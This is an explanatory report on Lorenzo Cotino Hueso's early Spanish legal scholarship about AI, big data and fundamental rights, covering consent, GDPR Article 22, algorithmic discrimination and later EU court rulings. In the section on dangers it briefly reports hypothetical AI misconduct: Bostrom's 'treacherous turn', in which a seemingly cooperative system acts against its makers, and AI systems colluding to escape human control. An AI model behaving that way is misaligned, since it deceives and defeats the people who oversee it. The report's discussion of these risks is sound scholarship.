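# Lorenzo Cotino Hueso's early writing on legal guarantees against AI, robotics and big data (2017–2019)

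## What did Cotino publish between 2017 and 2019, and why then?

Lorenzo Cotino Hueso is a Spanish professor of constitutional law at the University of Valencia. Since February 2025 he has also been president of the Spanish Data Protection Agency, which enforces the country's data protection law. Between 2017 and 2019 he published four Spanish-language studies on how artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and big data affect fundamental rights and what guarantees the law should require for their use. In Spanish legal writing, a guarantee (*garantía*) is a safeguard that makes a right effective, such as a duty to give reasons, an audit or an appeal. Neither Spain nor the European Union had a statute on AI at the time, so Cotino had to derive his guarantees from data protection law, anti-discrimination law, administrative procedure and a growing number of non-binding ethical declarations.

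On 19 February 2025, as a candidate for the agency's presidency, he described his career to a parliamentary committee (Congreso de los Diputados, 2025). He had taught constitutional law for almost thirty years. For nineteen of them he had also been a magistrate in the High Court of Justice of the Valencian Community, hearing disputes between citizens and the administration, and he counted more than a thousand judgments. He had served ten years on the regional transparency council and had founded Red Derecho TICS, a network of specialists in technology law. His years as a magistrate probably help explain why his proposals return so often to reasons, records and appeals, which a court needs before it can review an official decision. He was appointed six days after the hearing (Boletín Oficial del Estado, *Real Decreto 142/2025, de 25 de febrero*, 2025) and still held the office on 5 August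 2026, when he signed a staffing resolution (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026).

### The four texts

The earliest of the studies, Cotino's *Big data e inteligencia artificial* (2017), appeared in a special issue on data ethics in the applied ethics journal *Dilemata*. Cotino goes through rights one by one (equality, freedom of expression and information, fair procedure, data protection) and identifies where big data puts pressure on each. He often raises questions without resolving them. For instance, he asks whether freedom of expression covers machine-generated text and answers with a cautious yes "in principle". He also doubts whether lawyers can keep treating rights as something that only individuals hold and lose, a doubt that recurs throughout the later work.

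Cotino published the risks article in February 2019 in the *Revista General de Derecho Administrativo*, in an issue on algorithms and public law that he edited with Andrés Boix Palop. He summarised it a few months later in *Ética en el diseño para el desarrollo de una inteligencia artificial* (2019). According to that summary, the article opens with the technical vocabulary, then sorts the dangers of AI, from existential risk down to mass error, mass discrimination and what he calls "artificial stupidity". In the second half, on approaches to regulation, he matches kinds of risk with kinds of legal response. He especially recommends the precautionary principle and proactive responsibility, which means a duty to build compliance into a system beforehand and be able to prove it.

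Cotino takes a sceptical view in the ethics article, which dates from June 2019. He warns that a lawyer may find the principles of AI ethics a string of commonplaces, since constitutional law already starts from human dignity and fundamental rights. He still finds several uses for them. Ethics can address problems before harm occurs, whereas law mostly reacts afterwards. It can also identify practices that are lawful but socially unacceptable, and help judges and officials interpret rules as they appear. It suits companies and professions that regulate themselves through codes and committees. His model is the "public integrity" policy that governments use against corruption, which includes published commitments, codes of conduct, training and supervisory bodies that can impose sanctions. He ends by borrowing a phrase from the playwright Lope de Vega to say that the subject must now pass "from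 the muses to the theatre", that is, from principles to procedures.

Cotino gathers the legal guarantees in "Derecho y garantías ante el uso público y privado de inteligencia artificial" (the full title adds robotics and big data), a chapter in Marcelo Bauzá Reilly's edited volume *El Derecho de las TIC en Iberoamérica* (2019). Some later lists misprint the title as "Derechos y garantías". An Ibero-American federation of law and computing associations produced the volume in Uruguay, and Cotino writes for that readership, discussing Brazilian, French and United States law alongside the European rules. He starts with the technology and its dangers, moves on to ethics and new forms of regulation, and then covers the law on data protection and automated decisions, discrimination by algorithm, use by public bodies, and transparency. He finished this chapter last of the four, since he cites both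 earlier 2019 studies in it and discusses a court ruling of May 2019.

It is also the most useful of them for a reader who wants remedies. Its weakness is that Cotino fits a treatise's worth of material into thirty-odd pages and often reports a proposal without saying how far he would defend it.

### The law as it stood

Cotino submitted the 2017 article on 5 May 2017, less than three months after the European Parliament adopted the first of two resolutions that he cites constantly. In that resolution, of 16 February 2017, the Parliament asked the European Commission for civil law rules on robotics. As he describes it in the ethics article, its annex contained a code of conduct for robotics engineers, another for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Designers were to fit emergency stop buttons and make a robot's decisions traceable, and users were not to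 turn robots into weapons. In the second resolution, of 14 March 2017, on big data and fundamental rights, the Parliament warned that poor data could lead to biased algorithms and spurious correlations. Neither resolution was binding, but lawyers could see from them what worried the Parliament. Cotino used them much as he might have used the preamble to a statute, though no such statute existed yet.

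The binding law concerned personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had applied since May 2018, and Spain added Organic Law 3/2018 on data protection and digital rights on 5 December of that year. Cotino found one good and one bad example in the Spanish law. The law allowed biomedical researchers to use health data without the patient's consent and spelled out the safeguards: ethics committees, pseudonymisation, security measures and an impact assessment. It also let political parties compile data on people's political opinions, but referred only to "adequate guarantees" without specifying any. The Constitutional Court struck that provision down in May 2019. Cotino concluded from this contrast that a legislature must write the guarantees into the law itself if it wants to authorise large-scale data processing.

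In the 2019 chapter, Cotino remarks that data protection was sometimes almost the only legal regime that clearly applied to AI. But data protection law covers only information about identified or identifiable people, so a system that runs on properly anonymised data falls outside it, even if the system harms a neighbourhood or an ethnic group. Cotino put much of his effort in these years into finding other legal grounds for protection.

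Meanwhile, soft law was serving in place of binding rules. The Commission set out its AI policy in April 2018 and appointed a group of 52 experts, who published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and issued the final version in April 2019. Cotino is frank about the strategy's commercial side. Europe trailed the United States and China in patents and investment, and he concedes in the ethics article that high ethical standards might look naive when competitors do without them. He still judged the strategy intelligent, because Europe could not give up its standards on fundamental rights and might as well market "trustworthy AI" as a brand.

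Another reason for the timing was that, as he observes in the same article, law and ethics have usually responded late to new technologies, and this time people wanted them to respond in time. He thought 2019 was too early for detailed, comprehensive regulation but about the right time to settle principles.

The detailed regulation came in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act. El HuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported the publication of the full text of Spain's bill on the good use and governance of AI in June 2026. Cotino was by then an interested party, and in an interview that month, El HuffPost's *Lorenzo Cotino (AEPD): 'No llegamos tan lejos como China o EEUU'* (2026), he worried that the bill gave his agency, the AEPD, too small a part.

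### The technical terms

Cotino opens the 2019 chapter with definitions, several of them taken from official documents. He describes an algorithm as a sequence of steps for solving a problem, a set of commands by which a computer turns an input into an output. He uses the Commission's 2018 definition of AI as systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some degree of autonomy, to reach specific goals.

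In machine learning, the results do not depend on what humans specified in advance. People supply data, and the system finds patterns and correlations in them, which it uses to predict or recommend. No one directs the system while it runs, and its results may be hard to explain intuitively, which is why Cotino speaks of a "black box". Deep learning, a form of machine learning loosely inspired by the brain's networks of neurons, passes the data through successive layers and needs even less human intervention.

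These technologies depend on big data, which is usually described with a list of words beginning with V (volume, variety, velocity and value, often with veracity added). Cotino also counts the processing as part of the concept. He quotes the Parliament's definition, which covers the constant collection and analysis of large amounts of data from different sources, with algorithms, to generate correlations, trends and patterns.

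The distinction between deterministic and non-deterministic systems matters most legally. In a deterministic system, the algorithms fix the response completely in advance, however complicated they are. A non-deterministic system can give different and unforeseeable responses because it learns and its circumstances change.

An office that awards housing grants might use one of two programs. The first pays everyone with a household income below €15,000 and at least two children. Anyone can work out its answer by hand, and the answer stays the same unless somebody changes the rule. The second learns from past applications which features went with fraud, and updates itself every month as new files arrive. It might clear an application in March and flag an identical one in June, though no official has changed any rule. A rejected applicant can check the first program's decision against the regulations,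 but there may be no written rule for checking the second's.

A computer scientist would make this distinction differently. A trained model that has stopped learning can return the same output for the same input every time, which makes it deterministic in the technical sense, even though nobody may be able to explain that output. Cotino is really separating rules that people wrote from rules that a system extracted from data. That distinction is better for a lawyer, because a duty to give reasons is easy to meet in the first case and hard in the second. His vocabulary also reflects when he was writing. His examples are mostly systems that score, sort or predict, and general-purpose chatbots came into wide use some years later.

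### From extinction to a refused loan

The 2019 chapter lists many dangers of very different scale, the largest being existential risk. Cotino mentions the "singularity", the supposed moment at which AI outgrows human control, and the "treacherous turn" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a system that had seemed cooperative acts against its makers. He cites warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. He advises readers not to get carried away, but he does not dismiss the idea. He points out that even without machine consciousness, people might hand over decisions en masse to very capable systems, which then interact with one another. The existential risks also include an arms race in autonomous weapons.

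He then cites an objection from Ryan Calo, an American law professor. As Cotino reports it, Calo holds that talk of an "AI apocalypse" creates disproportionate fear, which damages public attitudes to the technology and distracts policymakers and people working on ethics and law from their task. The point about distraction can hold even if the risk is real, provided that time spent on the distant danger reduces the time spent on the near one. Cotino offers no evidence on whether it does, and he doesn't say whether he agrees with Calo. But nearly every guarantee in the rest of the chapter concerns systems that were already in use or about to be, which is close to what Calo advises. In the ethics article, Cotino briefly mentions the possibility that AI systems might collude to escape human control, and relies on experts for the view that, as of 2019, this was some decades away.

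Cotino then collects terms that cultural critics use to complain that people defer too readily to numbers: "algocracy", the "dictatorship of data" and "dataism". In 2016, the White House had warned of "data fundamentalism", the belief that numbers always represent objective truth.

The most concrete dangers on the list are ordinary decisions that go wrong. A profiling system can wrongly deny someone credit, a job, a university place, a subsidy or a public contract. It can pick the wrong person to inspect, search or arrest, stop a traveller from boarding a plane, or influence a prison sentence or a course of medical treatment. Cotino regards wrongful exclusion as almost worse than wrongful selection. He also describes how the system learns from each refusal, so that the next decision about that person, or about people like them, starts from a worse position. This part of the list also covers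 bias, discrimination, manipulation, loss of privacy and harm to democracy.

In the 2017 article, Cotino still argues, against more negative authors, that lawyers should welcome big data and AI in administrative, police and judicial decisions. He thinks an automated decision can be "very positive" if people use their intuition and expert knowledge to review or complete it, but that the stakes for individual rights call for the utmost prudence. He goes further in the 2019 chapter, where he expects a debate on whether public bodies should be obliged to use AI in some fields, and thinks an official who departs from a system's proposal may have to justify doing so. Such a duty is in tension with his earlier condition, because human review protects people only if the reviewer is free to disagree, and having to explain every disagreement makes it easier to accept the system's proposal.

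He has kept the same general attitude in office and has even used the same metaphor. In 2017 he cautioned against putting "sticks in the wheels" of innovation before trying more limited rules. In 2025 he told the Congreso de los Diputados that he did not want people to see the Data Protection Agency as a stick in the wheels of technological innovation.

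## Which constitutional rights did he say were at stake?

In *Big data e inteligencia artificial*, Cotino starts from the rights in the Spanish Constitution, which he thinks should also guide the law's response to big data and AI. He cites article numbers for three of the five headings below; this report adds the other two numbers.

| Right | Article | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and non-discrimination | 14 | Systems reproduce prejudice from old data and past decisions, and ignore people who produce little data |
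| Judicial protection and due process | 24 | Police, courts and officials rely on results that the person affected cannot examine |
| Dignity and free development of personality | 10.1 | Opaque techniques steer people's choices without their noticing |
| Data protection | 18.4 (not cited) | People lose control of their data, and companies infer sensitive facts from harmless ones |
| Freedom of expression and information | 20 (not cited) | Personalised feeds break up public debate, and software censors content automatically |

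Cotino's discussion of article 24 draws on American writers about due process, particularly Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz. They would let anyone affected by a big data decision see and dispute the evidence, much as a party to a trial can. He suspects that article 24 does not guarantee this, and that Europeans will get such information mainly through data protection law. He also questions whether police may use sensors and AI to read a suspect's bodily reactions during an interrogation, but leaves the question open.

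Cotino quotes the Constitutional Court's judgment 292/2000, which defines the right to data protection as a power to control one's personal data and what others do with it. In practice that control depended on consent, which he thought had already failed. The law also gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data on health, race or ideology. But a company may be able to infer someone's race from, say, smoking habits, without triggering those safeguards.

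Cotino reserves article 10.1, on dignity and the free development of personality, for problems that the specific rights do not cover. An individual cannot rely on it alone in an *amparo* (a personal appeal to the Constitutional Court), because article 53.2 limits these appeals to articles 14 to 29 and conscientious objection. The claimant therefore has to attach an argument about dignity to one of those rights.

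He also suggests that the law might need new rights, such as a right to cryptography, which he presents as an updated version of the "right to be let alone" that the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described in 1890. He spends only a couple of sentences on it and doesn't say whether a court could order someone to decrypt a message or whether companies would have to offer encryption. In his 2019 chapter in Bauzá Reilly's volume, he treats encryption only as a security measure that the law should encourage, with strong guarantees against "back doors".

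### Personalised news and machine speech

Scholars had argued since about 2000 over what personalised news does to democracy. The American law professor Cass Sunstein feared in *Republic.com* (2001) that people who filter their news would gather in "deliberative enclaves", reinforce one another's opinions and grow more extreme, until no common public forum remained. Cotino cites Blumler and Gurevitch, Gimmler, and Kellner for the opposing view that the internet widened the public sphere. They expected users to meet more varied opinions online than offline, often by chance through a link.

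Both sides could be right about different parts of the internet, since links encourage chance discoveries and a personalized feed can prevent them. Cotino describes the pessimists as perhaps the majority and says the effects are extremely hard to measure. He is more certain that technology now lets companies construct a separate reality around each person, on a mass scale.

This leads him to discuss manipulation. Following the Spanish author Ramón Martín Miralles, he distinguishes influencing people with arguments they can weigh from inducing a decision by methods they don't notice. He worries that companies could induce people to vote a certain way or push them towards xenophobia. As evidence, he says the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove "demonstrated" in 2014 how personalised news can manipulate mood.

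Solove's text is a blog post about an experiment at Facebook, not a study of his own. Cotino's bibliography gives it the editor, publisher and page numbers of an essay by Bruno Latour. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, reported the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, soon added a warning about it in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014). Facebook had relied on users' acceptance of its data use policy, and Verma was concerned that this might not amount to informed consent with a chance to opt out.

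The experiment ran for a week in January 2012 on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words in their News Feed, Facebook's selection of friends' posts, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, the software dropped each relevant post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in the participants' own posts.

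When there were fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When there were fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*, the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation among individuals) ranged from 0.001 to 0.02.

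That is weak evidence that anyone can control a particular person's mood. The researchers also measured vocabulary, which may be a poor guide to how people feel. *Digital emotional regulation paradox* (2025) reports in its literature review that later researchers replicated the effect on other platforms, which makes it more credible but not necessarily larger. Kramer and his co-authors defended the effect's importance by calculating that, at Facebook's scale in early 2013, an effect of 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in status updates.

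Cotino tentatively supports protecting machine-generated speech for a different reason. He relies on the American scholars Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski, and on the purpose of free expression, which is to circulate the information a democracy needs. He adds that his answer will need quite a few qualifications and that questions of liability for automated content remain. On this reasoning, the protection is for the audience, so nobody has to decide whether a machine can hold rights. But the case for protection weakens if the machine's output leaves the audience worse informed.

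### When the harm falls on a group

Kramer and his colleagues argued that an effect too small to matter to one person can matter across a population. Cotino makes a similar argument about fundamental rights. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lawyers normally treat a fundamental right as belonging to an individual, and they look for an injury to that individual.
2. Big data and AI may harm each individual so slightly that the harm is imperceptible from the point of view of the person who holds the right.
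3. The same practice may still have a significant effect on the rights of whole sectors of society.
4. Lawyers therefore need to work with a collective dimension of rights, which they do not usually do.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption Cotino doesn't spell out, that many slight harms can add up to a legal wrong even if the law may ignore each one alone.

An invented example, not one of Cotino's, helps to test this. Suppose a new scoring rule cuts the chance of a grant from 50% to 49% for each member of a group of 200,000 applicants. The group can expect 98,000 grants instead of 100,000. Only about 2% of the 102,000 people refused were refused because of the rule, so none of them can show that it was probably the reason. A local office with 100 applicants would expect to award one fewer grant, which would be hard to notice because chance alone typically moves its total by about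 five. Across the whole group, chance typically moves the total by only about 220, so a statistician would notice a shortfall of 2,000 at once.

So the harm can be real and provable even when no individual can prove they were harmed. It is less clear that society as a whole is injured, because if the budget is fixed, other applicants receive the 2,000 grants. The complaint must then be that the rule treated this group worse without a good reason, which is a complaint about equality.

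Cotino did not say in 2017 who could sue. His chapter in Fundación Ramón Areces' *Derecho y tecnologías* (2025) lists some existing routes, mostly from consumer law. Spanish law already provides for collective actions for compensation and for orders to stop a practice. Directive (EU) 2020/1828 adds remedies such as repair and contract termination, covers data protection, and requires proof only that the business broke the rules, not that it was at fault. These routes would suit a bank's customers but are a poor fit for people applying to a ministry for grants, who are not ordinarily consumers.

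The remedy is just as awkward. A court could order the ministry to drop the rule, which would help future applicants. Compensation is harder. If each grant was worth €3,000, dividing the lost €6 million among everyone refused would give them about €59 each, and 100,000 of them would have been refused anyway. The best remedy would be to run the old applications again without the rule. If the ministry kept good records and the system gives repeatable results, this would identify the 2,000 people who lost grants because of the rule, and they could bring individual claims. The collective dimension therefore matters most where nobody can reconstruct the decisions.

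In the 2025 chapter, Cotino also uses a comparison with environmental damage, which lawyers cannot assess from an individual's standpoint either. The comparison works well for harm to public debate, which everyone shares, but less well for grants, where the losers are particular people whom nobody can identify.

### Discrimination by algorithm

Cotino develops equality further than any other right. In 2017 he was already concerned that people who generate data, those with the means to collect it and those with the expertise to analyse it have unequal power over it. He called people who generate hardly any data "new pariahs", because decision-makers who rely on big data may overlook their needs.

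The 2019 chapter describes how a system can discriminate without anyone intending it, even when its designers are trying to be objective. The data may be incomplete, out of date, badly collected or biased against a group, or they may accurately record a society that discriminated. Designers can also introduce errors by choosing the wrong algorithm or giving a factor too much weight.

The system's own decisions then make the data worse, which drives the spiral of refusals that Cotino lists among the dangers of AI. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so its mistaken refusals don't show up as mistakes. Cotino says that to find the cause of a bias, investigators need as much access as possible to the system and its records, but above all they need to analyse its results.

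When a designer deliberately includes sex, race, religion or health as a factor, Cotino would apply several layers of law. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data and adds safeguards for solely automated decisions. Anti-discrimination law presumes that the different treatment is unacceptable, so whoever uses the system must pass a stricter test. For the police and criminal courts, Directive (EU) 2016/680 prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Because discrimination is already illegal, Cotino reads this as an even tighter limit, which would allow such profiling only very exceptionally.

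He contrasts this with the United States and cites *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). He reads the case to mean that an algorithm may not include race "because of" a discriminatory purpose, but that a court might allow race as a factor that improves accuracy "in spite of" its effects on a group. This probably stretches the case too far, because *McCleskey* concerned a death sentence under a Georgia law that did not mention race, whereas American courts apply their strictest test when the state openly classifies people by race.

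The case bears more directly on his argument about groups. Warren McCleskey had statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences, but the Supreme Court held that they did not prove discrimination in his own case. Cotino had described the same difficulty in 2017, that a pattern across many cases can fail to help an individual, though he does not connect it to McCleskey's case.

A ban on using race or sex is also easy to evade. Location, behaviour and preferences can reveal either, so a designer can leave out the forbidden trait and use a proxy for it. Cotino warns that some will do this on purpose. This limits one of his remedies, which is to program the algorithm to ignore forbidden factors or give them less weight. For example, a lender's system that ignores race but uses postcodes may still produce much the same refusals.

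Removing the proxies as well can ruin the system. Cotino insists that corrections must leave it effective and not lead to absurd results. A correction must also be necessary, reasonable and proportionate, or it may itself discriminate. He cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had outperformed minority candidates. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who had lost their chance of promotion. Cotino paraphrases the test as requiring strong evidence that discrimination will follow if nobody acts.

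The Court objected to throwing out results after people had sat the exam, but left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test. That fits Cotino's preference for acting early. He takes up the American scholar Andrew Selbst's idea of a discrimination impact assessment, modelled on environmental impact statements. He notes that the EU already has experience with gender impact assessments. He would include checks for discrimination in the data protection assessments that the GDPR requires, as part of a wider duty to design for compliance from the start.

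He points to the Commission expert group's April 2019 checklist for the content of an assessment. It has 19 questions on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers should ask whether their data represent the population, whether outsiders can report bias, and whether results vary under the same conditions. They should also ask how they measured fairness, but different measures can conflict. For example, a bank can approve the same share of two groups or approve everyone below the same predicted risk, but it usually can't do both if predicted risk differs between the groups. Cotino does not say which measure the law should prefer, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

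### His answers in 2024

In *Encuesta*, his December 2024 answers to a law journal's survey, Cotino Hueso (2025) still counts equality among the rights that AI affects most. He now adds that algorithms create new groups, which may be vulnerable without matching any traditional category such as race or sex. This strengthens the case for a collective dimension, since people may not know that they belong to such a group, let alone that they could organise. He had also proposed a section on "guarantees of social impact" for Spain's non-binding 2021 Charter of Digital Rights.

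In 2017 Cotino thought the effects of personalised news were extremely difficult to measure, but he now calls it undeniable that social networks have amplified polarisation, as Sunstein predicted. He offers no new measurements to explain the change. But he accepts that nobody has reliably proved that a disinformation campaign decided an election.

He has also become less protective of speech. He suggests that liberal democracies may have to consider whether deliberately false content deserves constitutional protection when its purpose is to undermine the constitutional system. This is compatible with his earlier argument for protecting machine-generated text, which was that democracy benefits from the flow of information. He still firmly opposes government control of content and prefers the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks they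 create and submit to audits.

Cotino has grown warier of declaring new rights. He does not rule them out, but would first adapt existing ones through legislation and case law. He says the digital rights in Spain's 2018 data protection law had neither symbolic force nor practical effect. He takes the same view of "neurorights", which would protect people's minds from intrusive technology and which Chile has written into its constitution. He argues that in Spain, the existing rights to freedom of thought, physical and moral integrity, and privacy already provide this protection. He does not mention the right to cryptography again, but he raises the possibility of a "right to AI", meaning a right to benefit from its use in fields such as health and education.

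## What protections did he propose wherever AI is used, by companies or by the state?

Cotino starts from the failure of consent, which *Big data e inteligencia artificial* attributes partly to how people behave. They won't give up the technology, few have a strong sense of privacy, and most consent by default. Their consent has become merely symbolic and lets companies do as they like.

His other reason is that a company collecting data may not know what it will use them for or which algorithms will process them, because machine learning finds correlations that nobody was looking for. The company then can't tell the user, and the user can't agree. This reason is stronger because it applies even to someone who reads every word of a privacy notice. Cotino cites Ricard Martínez, another constitutional lawyer, who in 2014 called it a fallacy that anyone could obtain consent for an unlimited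 quantity of data. Martínez wanted to confine consent to a "residual" role.

In his 2019 chapter in Bauzá Reilly's volume, Cotino adds that under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, consent may not count as free if a company makes a contract depend on data that the contract doesn't require. Yet social networks, online games and video services, he writes, collect enormous amounts of data unrelated to the service.

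Cotino prefers to make large-scale data processing lawful, even with health or biometric data, because he expects society to gain from it, but he wants guarantees in exchange. The same arguments could support a stricter rule. The GDPR requires a company to specify its purposes before it collects data, so a regulator could forbid collection by any company that can't name one.

### What he puts in its place

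The main replacement is proactive responsibility, which moves the work from the individual to the organisation. Cotino describes people as generally ignorant, unaware and even indolent about AI, so compliance can't depend on their complaints. Organisations must instead build data protection into a system from the start (Article 25 of the GDPR) and carry out an impact assessment (Article 35), in which they describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and evaluate the risks. Cotino writes as if any use of AI on people required an assessment. The GDPR requires one only where a high risk is likely, though scoring people for loans or jobs would normally qualify.

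Martínez Martínez (2019) defends a similar approach in *Inteligencia artificial desde el diseño* and gives a reason that Cotino leaves out. He argues that successful internet companies have made so much money that fines and compensation have become one more business cost. If he is right, penalties after the event deter very little, and the law has to influence the design itself.

An organisation still needs a legal basis for using the data. A statute can provide one, and Cotino contrasted the provisions on health research and political profiling in Spain's 2018 law. The health provision also imposed duties of transparency and confidentiality and protected patients against re-identification. The Constitutional Court struck down the political profiling provision (judgment 76/2019), holding that the legislature could not leave the guarantees to later regulations or to the data protection agency.

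The judgment supports Cotino's bargain, but the case was easy because the statute contained no guarantees at all. Deciding whether a long list of guarantees is good enough is much harder, and Cotino offers no test for that.

Another possible basis is an organisation's "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the interests of the people affected. Cotino wants more guarantees when the profile is more detailed, the consequences are more serious or the data is more sensitive. Advertising and data about children would rarely pass this test. A legitimate interest can't justify the most serious automated decisions, which fall under stricter rules in Article 22.

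### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Spanish law had contained a version since 1992, which Cotino says had been neglected, but AI suddenly made it important. In 2018, Brazil included the right in its new data protection law, and the Council of Europe added it to its data protection convention. The Council's version differs slightly in that it concerns decisions made without taking the person's views into account.

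Cotino mainly argues that the "right" in Article 22 is a set of special rules and guarantees on top of the general right to data protection. As a prohibition, Article 22 binds a bank from the start, whereas an ordinary right would let the bank automate its refusals until a customer objected.

He relies on the Article 29 Working Party, the former body of EU data protection authorities, but slightly overstates its view. According to him, it held that Article 22 should not be interpreted as a right. In its 2018 guidelines, the Working Party actually rejected reading it as "a right to be invoked", meaning one that protects only people who actively use it. It still regarded the article as giving people control over their data.

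The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since confirmed this in substance. It interpreted Article 22 for the first time in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after a German credit agency, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The judges called the article a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Like the Working Party, Cotino considers that a decision is not "solely" automated, and so falls outside Article 22, if a human reviews it and takes other factors into account. But if staff routinely apply an automatic profile without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Cotino says the reviewer must be "authorised and competent". The Working Party was more precise and required the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who checks refusals but cannot reverse them would not meet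 that requirement.

A clerk who confirmed 300 refusals in an eight-hour day, with 96 seconds for each and only the score to look at, would seem to be rubber-stamping them. The number of reversals alone wouldn't show whether the review was genuine, since a good system may rarely need correcting. What the clerk could see and do matters more. The impact assessment should help, because it has to record how far humans intervene.

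The GDPR does not define "significant" effects, but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of online credit and recruitment without human intervention as examples. The Working Party added decisions about healthcare and education. Cotino doubts that the article covers the millions of routine decisions that select each person's news and other content, although together those decisions may influence a whole political system or market.

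He accurately reports the Working Party's view that profiling for online advertising could be significant, for example if it is very intrusive or exploits someone's vulnerabilities. But he omits its earlier point that targeted advertising would not be significant in many typical cases. A personalised news feed is therefore harder to bring under Article 22 than his summary suggests.

| Case | Solely automated? | Significant effect? | Does Article 22 apply? |
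|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a loan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk rubber-stamps the refusal | Yes, in substance | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk truly reconsiders it | No | Yes | Not to the clerk's decision, but perhaps to the score behind it |
| Software selects a person's news | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |

The prohibition on solely automated decisions does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender will probably rely on the first exception. The Working Party read "necessary" narrowly, so a decision would not qualify if an equally effective but less intrusive method existed. It did accept that the volume of cases can make human review impractical. The third exception is awkward for Cotino because it lets consent lift the prohibition, and he considers consent broken. For example,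 someone who needs a loan and has to tick a box to get it isn't choosing very freely.

If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can at least demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. So even a lawful refusal by software should become the third case in the table if the applicant asks. If the lender relies on a law, that law must provide safeguards. The CJEU held that these must include the same three rights, sound statistical methods, and measures against errors and discrimination.

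Cotino also lists the Working Party's suggestions for good practice, which include regular quality checks, audits of algorithms (by independent outsiders if the impact is high), contractual assurances about algorithms bought from other companies, and clear deadlines for appeals. These would probably help more people than the right to contest, since few applicants can tell that a system has treated them wrongly. But they are only recommendations, so companies can decline to follow them.

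**Sensitive data and children.** Under the GDPR, a solely automated decision may use sensitive data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require suitable safeguards. The GDPR is inconsistent about children. According to its preamble, such decisions should not concern a child, but the article on automated decisions contains no such ban. Cotino concludes that automated decisions about children are not absolutely prohibited but need stronger guarantees. Veale and Edwards (2017), in *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions in the Article 29 Working Party*, had already found the draft guidelines only partly clear on children and on whether people have a "right to an explanation".

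The company must provide meaningful information about the logic involved, the importance of the processing and its expected consequences. Cotino takes the details from the Working Party, which says the company should explain which categories of data it uses and why they are relevant, how it builds the profile (including any statistics), why the profile is relevant, and how it uses the profile to decide about the person. Most of this describes the system in general, so a refused applicant could receive all of it and still not know what to change before applying again.

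### What the courts changed

Cotino saw that even very important decisions could fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR if a human had some involvement in them. He reassured readers that general data protection law would still apply. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment has since brought some of these cases under Article 22.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. On that view she could not get a full explanation from either company, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

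The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to the lender.

A clerk who truly reconsiders might carefully read 1,000 files with low scores and still refuse 970. The clerk would pass the Working Party's test, which concerns the quality of the review, but the score may still have determined nearly every result, which is what matters under the Court's test. A careful review therefore does not necessarily free the credit agency from its duties. The judgment concerned a score from an outside company, so its effect is less clear when a bank calculates its own. The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection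 authority immediately compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for others.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the Court considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how much the outcome would have changed with different personal data. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling goes further than Cotino's list but fits his view that the guarantees are what matter.

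In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that may make the exceptions easier to use. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision, which would remove much of the Working Party's narrow reading of "necessary". The current wording continues to apply unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

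These protections do little for users of a news feed. An effect as small as the one in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment would hardly count as significant for any one user. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses feeds more directly by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use profiling.

### Ethics, precaution and experimental rules

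Cotino's broader regulatory ideas are less developed. Despite his scepticism, he values AI ethics as an early warning. He would combine it with the precautionary principle, following a Commission document from 2000. Whoever alleges a risk must first provide evidence, and the authorities may then require the producer to show that the product is safe. The authorities' measures must be proportionate and consistent with their decisions in similar cases.

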